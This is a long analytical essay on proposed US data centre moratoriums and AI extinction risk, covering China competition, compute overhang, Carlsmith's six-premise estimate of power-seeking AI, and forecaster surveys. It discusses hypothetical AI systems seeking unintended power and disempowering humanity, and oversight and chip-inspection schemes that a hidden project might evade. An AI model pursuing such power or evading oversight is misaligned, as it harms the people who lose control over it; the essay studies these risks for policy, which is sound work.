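The most common objection to a national ban is that China would overtake the United States. Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who suggests calling the bill the "Hand China the Lead on AI Act". Among Democratic senators, John Fetterman described such a moratorium as "China First" and Mark Warner called it "idiocy".

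Lacalle says China can finish a 100 MW data centre in less than 12 months, while the United States needs about 24. He expects China's data centre capacity to grow from 32 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 40 a year later and more than 60 by 2030. China's main difficulty is getting advanced chips, because the United States restricts their export. He argues that a moratorium would add a self-imposed obstacle for the United States.

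Lacalle's own figures suggest that a short freeze wouldn't end the United States' lead in compute. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven to one. If American compute stopped growing, China would need about 22 months to catch up by tripling its compute every year, or almost three years by doubling it. Lacalle replies that the rate at which a country adds compute matters more than the amount it already has. He is right about a freeze with no end date, which the bill could become. But a company trains a model on the chips it has, so a sevenfold lead would still be a large advantage during the first year.

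The bill's export ban would also make it harder for China to get chips, and Lacalle considers the supply of chips China's main constraint. The ban could have the opposite effect over time if it gave Chinese companies a larger market for their own chips, including in countries that now buy American ones.

Even if China did catch up, that alone would not make extinction more likely. Thierer and Lacalle are mainly worried about American prosperity and power. If a superintelligence would be just as lethal whoever built it, a ban would still delay extinction until a Chinese company was ready to build one. The ban would increase the risk if Chinese developers were less careful than American ones, or if American companies cut back on safety work to regain their lead once the ban ended. Some people who fear extinction prefer that American companies build superintelligence first, because they employ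 safety researchers and work in a country with a free press. That preference is reasonable, but it depends on how much difference those researchers make.

### The dispute among people who fear extinction

Some supporters of a moratorium think it makes no sense to believe that AI may kill everyone and yet oppose a law against building more of it. They value even a temporary delay, as a patient with incurable cancer values a treatment that gives them extra years. They also hope a ban would show researchers and other governments that stopping AI is a serious option, and so make stronger measures easier to pass.

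Masley's position is still consistent, because he doubts that the bans now spreading across the country would slow dangerous AI. He thinks the backlash against data centres is neutral or somewhat harmful for AI safety, but calls his views speculative. His main worry is that voters may come to see a ban on data centres as the toughest policy on AI. Politicians could then get full credit for acting just by supporting a ban, and a later bill to regulate the models themselves may seem unnecessary.

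He also thinks false claims about data centres make people less likely to take advanced AI seriously. Someone who believes that a chatbot wastes enormous amounts of water on useless answers has little reason to worry about what it might be able to do in ten years. If local bans push companies to spread their chips among many smaller buildings, governments would also find it harder to see where anyone is training a powerful model.

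However, Masley thinks a national moratorium with strict export controls might be good policy, and Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez have proposed roughly that. His argument is therefore a good one against relying on state bans, but he gives little reason to reject the federal bill, except that campaigning for it might distract voters from regulation of the models.

In March, other critics who fear extinction worried that a bill from Sanders would make AI safety look like a left-wing cause. This now seems less likely. A Republican governor paused data centres in Texas, and a July poll by Quinnipiac found that 74% of Pennsylvania voters opposed an AI data centre in their community, and that Republicans, Democrats and independents agreed, as Truth on the Market reports.

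More importantly, supporters of a ban want different things from it. The National Memo favours a slower buildout partly because it could make AI investment more sustainable and reduce the damage from a financial crash. People who support a pause for that reason still want companies to build, but more steadily. Residents worried about their electricity bills might drop their opposition if AI companies paid for their own power stations. A ban that depends on their votes could end without anyone having made AI safer.

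A moratorium could therefore reduce the risk or only postpone it, depending on how people used the extra time. Brookings argues that a pause works only if officials use it to gather data, make the industry more transparent and work with companies and residents. The left-wing magazine Jacobin calls a ban on construction a tempting shortcut and says the harder task is to build democratic oversight of how AI develops. Neither is mainly concerned with extinction, but the same point applies to it. Eight months without new American data centres would help little if safety researchers needed the 30 years that Yudkowsky expects.

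Sanders has also sponsored the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit the development of superintelligence. It addresses extinction more directly than the moratorium and wouldn't stop companies from building data centres for ordinary uses. But it would be harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to find out what companies were doing with their chips.

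## The argument that building more compute now lowers the risk

City Journal's *Worried About AI?* (2026) recommends building more data centres, on the grounds that slowing the development of frontier models will require more computing power. City Journal is the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank.

Building more compute now could lower the risk of human extinction, compared with not building it, if either of two arguments is right. The first is that if companies stopped training larger models and spent the time making current ones safer, they would need plenty of chips for tests and experiments. The second, which is older, is that slowing AI development is itself dangerous because unused computing power builds up in the meantime. Someone could accept either argument and still think AI might kill everyone.

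### Compute overhang

In a February 2023 post about OpenAI's plans, its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for a slow "takeoff", meaning a slow transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, because it would give people more time to solve the safety problem and adapt. He thought a slow takeoff was more likely if human-level AI arrived soon, while there was less of a compute overhang (spare computing power that developers could suddenly put to use).

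Suppose the first human-level system needs almost every chip its developer can get. The developer has to wait for more chips before training a much larger system or running many more copies, and people can meanwhile study the first system. If nobody builds that system until ten years later, when chips are cheap and plentiful, its developer could run a huge number of copies on the first day.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists further reasons why fast progress now might be safer. Steady progress makes it harder for one developer to get far ahead of the rest, and people make better decisions when they know what AI can do. If the money available for hardware grows by a fixed amount each year, spending it early might force slower progress later, which would leave more time with AI advanced enough to learn from but not yet catastrophic. She finds all of these reasons plausible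 but thinks almost all of them could go either way.

### What builds up during a pause

The size of an overhang depends on what a pause restricts. Suppose governments hold training compute flat for three years. Meanwhile, algorithms become three times as efficient each year and the world's stock of AI chips grows tenfold. Effective compute is

effective compute = training compute × efficiency of algorithms

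Over the three years, the efficiency of algorithms grows by a factor of 3³, or 27. If training compute then rises tenfold along with the stock of chips, effective compute ends up 27 × 10, or 270, times as high as at the start. How much of that increase comes as a sudden jump depends on the policy:

| What governments restrict for three years | Growth in effective compute during those years | Possible jump afterwards |
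|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 270-fold | None |
| The size of training runs | 27-fold | 10-fold |
| All new training runs | None | 270-fold |
| The stock of chips, and so the size of training runs | 27-fold | None |
| The stock of chips and all new training runs | None | 27-fold |

If governments limit only the size of training runs, developers can still train gradually better models within the limit by improving their algorithms, but the tenfold growth in chips takes effect all at once when the limit is lifted. At the usual rate in this example, effective compute would take about 15 months to grow tenfold. If governments also stop the stock of chips from growing, there are no extra chips to use when the limit ends. A total ban on training produces the biggest jump because unused improvements in algorithms accumulate along with the chips.

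The assumption about chips is realistic. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues cite Epoch AI figures of about 20 million AI chips today, doubling roughly every nine months and reaching about 200 million by the end of 2028. At that rate, tenfold growth takes two and a half years. But companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for larger training runs, and algorithms would improve more slowly with fewer large experiments. So the jumps in the table are probably too big.

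A ban on new data centres, like the one proposed in the United States, would limit buildings but not chips or training runs, so companies could in principle stockpile chips until it ended. Even without a national ban, the Bloomberg columnist Chris Bryant, quoted in The Week, warns that construction delays could leave AI companies with more chips than they have room to run. But stockpiled chips can't train anything until companies build data centres and connect the power, so they would come into use over months or years. Few companies would want to pay for chips that became outdated in storage.

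Even the largest jump in the table only takes AI to where it would have been without a pause. The danger has to come from the suddenness of the jump. People would have had no experience with the models in between, but safety researchers would have had three extra years. The overhang makes a pause harmful only if the lost experience matters more than the extra time. This could be true if safety research on older models were nearly useless for newer ones.

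Governments could also avoid most of the jump by ending the pause gradually. In a 2026 essay on restraint in AI development, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls it misleading to imagine a single pause after which the race resumes as before. He would prefer safety standards that apply at each new level of capability, with a way for developers to get approval for the next step. In the example, regulators could let training runs double in size every few months, provided the last set of models had proved safe.

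### Altman's plans for more chips

In February 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks with investors, including the United Arab Emirates, to raise up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Critics accused him of contradicting himself, because a year earlier he had argued for building human-level AI while spare compute was limited.

Altman's defenders can reply that new chips aren't an overhang if developers use them as soon as they are made. People could then learn from each somewhat larger model what was coming next. This is a fair point about a pause, when chips might sit idle or do other work, but it doesn't support the original argument, which was that a shortage of chips would slow the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. A much larger supply would weaken that constraint whether or not the chips had been idle beforehand.

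The overhang argument therefore gives little support to the buildout. At most, it is a reason to train powerful models soon on the chips that already exist. If the number of chips limits how fast a takeoff can go, making more of them allows a faster takeoff, which is the outcome the buildout is supposed to prevent.

### Computing power for safety research

A better argument for more data centres is that safety work needs them. Carlsmith expects AI systems to do much of the research on alignment, because human researchers are scarce and slow. Any policy of restraint would then have to allow enough inference compute for this work and access to models capable of doing it. AI could also help people defend themselves against dangerous AI, for example by improving the technology that governments use to monitor chips.

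Even some alternatives to alignment research could need a lot of compute. Yudkowsky and Soares would like to use a long halt to make people more intelligent, so that they could solve the alignment problem. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on changing biological brains. Whole brain emulation, which copies the workings of a human brain into a computer, could produce researchers who think faster and exist in many copies, but they would need chips to run on. Carlsmith thinks this technology is still quite far away.

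None of this shows that safety research needs more data centres than the world already has. A pause on larger training runs would free up many of the chips that companies now use for training and for the experiments that lead up to it. If OpenAI's division of compute in 2025 is typical, a leading company uses roughly half of its chips for research and training. Moving a fifth of those to safety research would give it about a tenth of the company's compute.

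More data centres also help capability research, the work that makes AI more powerful. Suppose a company gives safety research 5% of its compute. If it doubles its chips and keeps the same proportions, safety and capability research both get twice as much compute. The buildout lowers the risk only if safety research benefits more from the extra chips than capability research does. That may be true of some safety experiments that need a lot of compute, but a rule reserving a larger share for safety would support them more directly.

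### Whether large sites are easier to watch

Masley thinks it is in some ways very lucky that training a frontier model currently takes a huge campus that gives off a lot of heat. He worries that local bans could scatter training among smaller buildings, which would make it harder to find, as would putting chips in space. If opposition pushed companies abroad, more training would happen beyond the reach of the US government, though he isn't sure whether that would be good or bad.

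This is a good reason to prefer a few large sites to many small ones, but not to want more computing power overall. Governments could allow a handful of large campuses and still limit the total number of chips. Being able to see a data centre also doesn't improve safety unless somebody has the authority to inspect it and stop what is running there. Carlsmith suggests that countries in an international agreement could build their approved data centres in places vulnerable to attack, so that others could destroy them if the agreement broke down.

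Limits on chips alone would weaken as algorithms improved, which is why the draft treaty by Yudkowsky and Soares also restricts research. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. If the leading developer paused, a secret project with a tenth of its compute would catch up in

8 months × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months

A project with a hundredth of its compute would need about four and a half years. Carlsmith notes that the rate could fall during a pause, or rise if AI did the research. He thinks a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident of preventing anyone from building AI that could end the world for at least a few years, and possibly quite a bit longer.

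Building more chips before such an agreement would make it harder to enforce. If inspectors missed 1% of today's 20 million chips, a secret project could have 200,000. If governments waited until there were 200 million, the same 1% would be two million. The secret project would be just as far behind the largest legal developer in relative terms, but it would need much less algorithmic progress to reach any given level of danger.

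Inspectors would also have to judge whether a new model was safe, and large, visible sites don't solve this problem. Carlsmith thinks it could be harder than finding the data centre. To show that its model was safe, a developer might have to reveal its best methods. The United States would worry that an international inspector was passing them to China, and China would worry about the reverse.

### If language models are a dead end

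Another argument for leaving the buildout alone is that language models may never become generally intelligent, in which case companies are putting enormous sums and many of the best researchers into a method that won't produce a superintelligence. If investors lose faith around 2030, funding for every kind of AI could collapse. A limit on data centres might instead push companies to look for a better method now, while they still have plenty of money.

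One supporter of restrictions on data centres takes this argument seriously but is unsure whether it is right. Excitement about language models may have also increased funding for other AI methods. Even if language models never become generally intelligent, they could help researchers find a method to replace them. A ban might also discourage AI research more than a financial crash would, because it would signal that the public didn't want such systems at all. On balance, this supporter still prefers to limit computing power and distrusts the idea of encouraging companies to make a mistake.

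That conclusion seems right. The buildout would reduce the risk in this way only if language models failed, the money spent on them did little to advance the alternatives, and their failure also discouraged investors from funding those alternatives. A new method would probably also run on the same chips, so a crash would leave data centres full of cheap computing power for whoever found it, which is the kind of overhang that Altman warned about.

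### The costs of waiting

Carlsmith supports restraint but grants that it has real drawbacks. One is that delay leaves people exposed for longer to other disasters, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, that a safe superintelligence might protect them from. He puts the risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year. Even if a safe superintelligence would eliminate that risk, a three-year delay would add only about 0.3 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI from, say, 5% to 4.5%.

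The comparison is closer for people who care mainly about their own lives. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If a safe superintelligence could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk from AI by at least 0.75 percentage points to improve an average person's chances of survival. Carlsmith thinks the first few years of a delay could quite easily achieve this, but is less sure about decades. The case for delay depends on how fast the risk falls. Even if the chance of disaster were 99%, a delay that did nothing to reduce it would only postpone the disaster.

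A longer wait could also give authoritarian governments time to catch up, or lead countries to put all AI development under a single, dangerously powerful project. Concentration of power is Carlsmith's biggest worry about restraint. But neither outcome is extinction, so these are stronger reasons to think restraint could be bad overall than to think the buildout makes extinction less likely.

Some people think careful developers should build faster so that careless ones don't build superintelligence first. Whether this lowers the risk depends heavily on what the rival does, as Carlsmith shows with an invented example. In it, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Building it first therefore lowers the risk by ten percentage points if the rival is going to rush anyway, but rushing raises it by 40 points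 if the rival would have held back. Each country might therefore be willing to slow down if it trusted the other to do the same.

Going slower can be the better choice even when the rival is racing. Grace describes a model in which a misaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival spends nothing on safety, and half of your own safety work also makes the rival's AI safer. Putting everything into safety is the best choice in this model even though it leaves you no chance of winning, because making the rival's AI safer is worth more than an even chance of winning without any safety work. She admits that such models are flawed, but they show that more data centres for the careful side wouldn't necessarily reduce the risk.

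Grace also thinks even a short delay could be valuable. One year gives the world eight billion more person-years, and only a tiny part of that time would have to go into useful work on the problem. A one-year delay could also lead to a longer one, because governments change, rivals sometimes become willing to talk, and public opinion can shift quickly, as it did at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

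### Whether a later failure would be worse

A more radical argument is that trying to prevent AI failures may itself be a mistake. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so it would be kinder to refuse. Falling now might break a few bones, but falling from higher up could kill her.

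Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne apply the same reasoning to AI. Suppose that a serious failure is certain, and that the expected harm is greater the more powerful AI is when it first fails. Then safety measures that postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful make the expected outcome worse. They regard this as a puzzle for people who work on AI safety, who need to say which premise is false.

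One reply is that safety measures might prevent the failure altogether. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because safety depends on fallible people and has to work nearly every time, while a powerful system can do enormous damage almost at random. Perfect safety may be impossible, but that doesn't make failure certain. Safety measures that reduce the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 5% can be worthwhile even if the catastrophe would be somewhat worse.

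The argument also covers only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. If the village is saved, the first attack will be the one on the town and will kill more people, but saving the village is still clearly right. They reply that an early AI disaster might frighten people into preventing later ones. However, the climber's first fall ends her climb, whereas companies could carry on after a failure. The attack on Hugging Face was a much milder warning, and it didn't end the buildout.

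Cappelen and colleagues' reasoning resembles the overhang argument, since both hold that delaying trouble can make it worse. If chips pile up during a pause on training, AI could jump past the levels at which a failure would have been bad but survivable. But unlike the climber's chalk, a limit on chips would hold AI at lower levels, where a failure would do less harm. Cappelen and colleagues themselves mention hardware restrictions as a policy that might follow from their argument.

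## Carlsmith's calculation and what forecasters make of the risk

Carlsmith (2021) estimated about a 5% chance that AI systems seeking power nobody meant them to have would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, he divides the argument for this risk into six premises, gives each a probability and multiplies them. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

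### The six premises

Carlsmith worries about what he calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand fairly accurately what they would gain from having power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

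| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | A reason it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | AI may progress too slowly |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Specialised systems that don't plan may do the work just as well |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | Training and testing may remove most of the tendency |
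| 4. Some of these systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller incidents may make people act first |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly everyone is permanently disempowered | 40% | People may contain and correct the failures |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | A future run by AI might still be a good one |

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%

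The argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion or a single dominant AI. It depends heavily on the fifth premise, because a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost and very far from losing control of the world. Carlsmith thinks people might well recover from failures on that scale by recalling products, passing laws or agreeing international bans. But he also thinks things would look dire by then, because people would already have failed to prevent the earlier stages.

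Carlsmith asks readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. His later revision is therefore a smaller change than it sounds. The result doubles if each of the first five probabilities rises by about 15% of its value, so that 65% becomes 75% and 40% becomes 46%.

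Carlsmith's 5% estimate is broader than extinction, because it includes outcomes in which humanity survives. His first five premises give a 5.4% chance that AI permanently disempowers nearly everyone. An AI might do this by killing people, but Carlsmith notes that it could also gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling useful services. If such a takeover had a 10% chance of eventually killing everyone, the risk of extinction by this route would be about 0.5%, and if it had a 50% chance, the risk would be 2.7%. The obstacles that RAND found to killing every last person affect the chance that a takeover leads to extinction, which Carlsmith doesn't estimate.

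### What the buildout could change

Data centres most obviously affect the first premise. If less compute lowered its probability from 65% to 50% and left the other five premises unchanged, the product would fall from about 5.1% to 4.0%. The 50% is invented, but cutting the first premise's probability by 23% cuts the product by 23% even if the other premises are far less likely than Carlsmith thinks.

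The other premises might not stay the same, however. A slower buildout could give researchers more time to make AI safe, which would lower the third premise, and leave fewer chips for hostile systems to run on, which would lower the fifth. A compute overhang could raise the fifth by leaving people less time to correct failures. In the table, every change is invented:

| Effect of less compute | Product |
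|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Premise 1 falls to 50% | 4.0% |
| Premise 1 falls to 50%, and premises 3 and 5 each fall to 35% | 3.0% |
| Premise 1 falls to 50%, but premise 5 rises to 52% | 5.1% |

In the last row, a fairly modest increase in the probability of the fifth premise cancels the benefit of slower progress. Anyone who uses Carlsmith's calculation to argue for or against data centres therefore has to say how the probabilities of the later premises would change.

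A delay past the 2070 deadline would cut the calculated risk to zero, even if people faced the same systems a few years later. But AI has advanced quickly since 2021, so 65% is probably too low now for the first premise. At 95%, with the other premises unchanged, the product is 7.5%. There would still be more than 40 years left to build APS systems, so slower construction might lower the first premise only to 90%, which would reduce the product by 0.4 percentage points. If powerful AI is nearly certain by 2070, a slower buildout can do little to reduce the risk by preventing it, and would have to help mainly by making the later premises less likely.

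### Whether multiplying premises biases the result

A long chain of premises can make almost anything look unlikely. Ten premises at 90% each give a product of 35%, and twenty give 12%. People tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so splitting an argument into more steps may lower the final probability even if nobody has learned anything new. They may also judge later premises without fully assuming that the earlier ones have come true. If AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts, that is a sign that the world is bad at controlling it. Yudkowsky calls this sort of error the "multiple stage fallacy".

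*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a related objection, that Carlsmith asks whether people will avoid a catastrophe when he should ask whether they will reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Nate Soares thinks survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right. Using three premises at 85%, 95% and 95%, he put the risk at about 77%. Most of the difference between his figure and Carlsmith's comes from the probabilities rather than the number of premises, since six premises at 95% would still give 74%.

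A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that a 5% risk means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed far too confident to the commenter. Carlsmith replied that not dividing a claim into premises can hide how many things have to go wrong for it to be true. He also redid the calculation with three premises instead of six, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check because, as he admits, he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

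Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* provides better evidence. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked a group of superforecasters to assess the same premises. Their median estimate for the whole argument in May 2023 was 1%, but multiplying their medians for the six premises gives only 0.2%. The comparison isn't exact, because the product of the medians needn't equal the median of the forecasters' individual products. But a fivefold gap suggests that multiplication can give a much lower answer than a direct judgment.

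The calculation also leaves out some routes to the same outcome. Somebody might build an APS system out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or a company might release one by accident. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases, so he treats the product as a lower bound. That holds only if his six probabilities are right. If each true probability is nine-tenths of his estimate, the product falls by almost half, to 2.7%.

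Carlsmith gives two reasons to suspect that his numbers are too high. His scenario is one very specific way the future could go, and predictions of that kind are usually wrong. He also discusses it mostly with friends and colleagues, many of whom chose their work because they worry about AI. He tried to allow for both, but nobody can say whether he allowed enough. There are biases in both directions, and there is no good reason to think they cancel out.

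### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the question round and ask how humanity could survive. They describe four possibilities:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity.
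- Oversight: some systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect them and switch them off.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The risk is therefore the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each of these chances is 50%, the risk is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. That is close to Carlsmith's figure, but the agreement means little because the 50% is only an example.

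This approach puts the burden of proof on people who expect humanity to survive. Cappelen and colleagues argue that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident to rule out any significant risk. Whether that is true depends on what counts as significant. If the four possibilities are equally reliable, each needs about a 68% chance of working to bring the risk down to 1%, and about 82% to bring it down to 0.1%. Someone with good evidence for at least some of the four could reasonably accept the first estimate, and perhaps the second.

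The numbers look worse for optimists because the paper considers the next few thousand years. An oversight system with a 0.1% chance of failing each year has only about a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 years. The paper also defines "destruction" broadly, to include extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. Its result is therefore even less of an estimate of extinction risk than Carlsmith's.

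The philosopher Leonard Dung objects that there may be other ways to survive, such as friendly AI systems keeping hostile ones in check, in which case the method gives only an upper bound on the risk. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle and are happy to add friendly AI as a fifth possibility. They compare their method to listing the reasons a friend might skip a party. The list may be incomplete, but if it includes illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, the friend probably won't stay away for some other reason. This comparison makes their list seem more reliable than it is, because people know from experience why friends skip parties but have no experience of surviving a superintelligence.

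Vredenburgh thinks the model can also leave out some of the danger, because a technical plateau wouldn't prevent the gradual collapse that Kasirzadeh describes. Cappelen and colleagues answer that AI capable of destroying humanity over hundreds of years would count as extremely powerful, so there would have been no plateau. That keeps the categories consistent, but it makes a technical plateau less likely than it first sounds, because AI would have to stop improving before it could destroy humanity even over centuries.

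Over thousands of years, the present buildout has almost no effect on whether there is a technical plateau. More chips won't remove scientific barriers, and if there are no such barriers, someone will eventually have enough chips. Data centres matter more to the other three possibilities. Building them quickly might make a ban harder by creating a large industry that opposes it, or leave too little time to make alignment and oversight work.

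### What researchers and forecasters expect

Individual estimates cover almost the whole possible range. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists Yann LeCun at 0%, Geoffrey Hinton at about 50% and Eliezer Yudkowsky at almost 100%. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. Sanders's moratorium bill cites Hinton for 10 to 20%, so even one person's number can vary with the source. Surveys and tournaments are a little more informative because everyone answers the same question.

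| Who | When | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in a forecasting tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | About 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | About 0.4% |
| Superforecasters reviewing Carlsmith's report | May 2023 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 1% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | Late 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no deadline | 5% |

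The first two rows come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters. It counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. Participants also estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median was 12% for AI experts and about 2% for superforecasters. Dividing one median by another is rough, but both groups seem to have thought that about one such catastrophe in four or five would end in extinction. They disagreed mainly about how likely such a catastrophe was.

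The organisers wanted participants to persuade one another, but the groups still disagreed at the end, perhaps because participants hardly tried. One participant, commenting on Carlsmith's post about the superforecasters, wrote that their subgroup had barely argued and that most superforecasters hadn't engaged with the arguments in any depth.

The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a more intensive study in April and May 2023, which it describes in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were worried about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the worried participants. Both groups spent eight weeks on the question, and the typical sceptic put in about 80 hours.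 At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the risk was still about 20% and the sceptics' was about 0.1%.

This makes it hard to blame the disagreement on a lack of time or information. But the institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, and 22 people can't represent experts in general. The result isn't evidence about which group is right, but it does suggest that averaging the two groups' estimates would be a mistake, because almost nobody in either group would accept the average of 10%.

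The last row of the table comes from a survey by Grace's organisation, AI Impacts. The median was 5%, but respondents agreed very little. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the mean was 16.2% and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0 to 70%. The answers also depended on the wording. When AI Impacts asked other respondents about the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%. A more specific event can't be more likely than the general one, so many researchers were probably giving a rough impression of danger, not a calculated probability.

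*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* also reports AI models' own estimates, which averaged 10.2% and varied much less than the researchers' estimates. Most of the models named loss of control over AI as the main cause. Their estimates shouldn't count as separate evidence, because the models learned from what people have written about the subject.

### How well the forecasters predicted AI progress

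Both groups in the tournament underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In 2022 the superforecasters gave about a 2% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and the AI experts gave about 9%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

AI researchers have also brought their forecasts forward. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini report that the researchers in the 2023 survey gave even odds of AI surpassing humans in general by 2047. That was 13 years earlier than AI Impacts had found a year before. Good Judgment's superforecasters gave a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2070, while forecasters on the website Metaculus expected it by 2032. Their definitions differ, however.

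These errors are a reason to distrust the groups' dates, but they matter less for the risk estimates. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises already gave an 80% chance that people could build APS systems by 2070. Raising that to 100% only increases the product of their medians from 0.21% to 0.26%. They gave low estimates because they expected people to stay in control of powerful AI, and a mathematics competition doesn't test that. People who underestimate AI's abilities may also underestimate what it could do against us, but nobody can check this from their record so far.

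### Whether the probabilities should guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should ignore such numbers. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid using past impacts and well-tested physics. Extinction caused by AI has no past cases and no accepted theory, so estimates of its probability rest on personal judgment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which takes the danger seriously, agrees that there is no standard method for calculating P(doom), and adds that people mean different things by "doom".

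Narayanan and Kapoor argue that good forecasters don't solve this problem, because a good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence that they can predict rare and unprecedented events. Forecasts of 1% and 0.01% will both look right as long as nothing happens. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a government needs reasons the public can examine before it restricts what people may do, and that a guess written as a percentage doesn't meet that standard. They don't claim that the risk is zero, and they support policies that would make sense across a wide range of estimates.

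*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) had already responded to this kind of argument. It compares AI to the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers warned NASA before the fatal launch in 1986. They had no large statistical trials either, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. When a choice can't be avoided, doing nothing is one of the options, and officials have to use whatever rough estimates they have. For example, a government may believe that no economic benefit could justify a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. If it then approves a huge expansion of data centres, it is acting as if the added risk is lower than that, even if it never writes down a number.

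This is right, and it means refusing to estimate the risk doesn't make a policy neutral. But it doesn't make any particular estimate reliable. The Challenger engineers also had physical evidence from earlier flights that the seals on the rocket boosters could fail in cold weather. Nobody has comparable evidence about an AI takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a law shouldn't depend on whether the risk is 1% or 5%, because nobody can tell those apart.

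If small probabilities of enormous disasters always justified caution, people could block almost anything by claiming that it might end the world. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. That is less clear for data centres, because only part of the risk depends on them. Suppose AI has a 0.4% chance of causing extinction by 2100, as the superforecasters thought, and the buildout is responsible for a tenth of that. The buildout then adds 0.04 percentage points, or one chance in 2,500. With 8 billion people alive, that is about 3 million expected deaths, which would justify a lot of caution. But the "tenth" is invented, and none of the surveys in the table asked how much of the risk comes from building more computing power.

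### Which premises divide the two sides

The superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises were more worried than he was about the first three and much less worried about the last three.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 58% |
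| 4. More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

Carlsmith and the superforecasters differ by far the most on the fifth premise, which he considers eight times as likely as they do. If they adopted his 40% and kept their other numbers, the product of their estimates would rise from 0.2% to 1.7%. The sixth premise is partly a question of values, as Carlsmith points out, so forecasting skill helps less there. He lowered his estimate only somewhat in response to the superforecasters, because their written arguments didn't persuade him and they have a short record on questions about the distant future.

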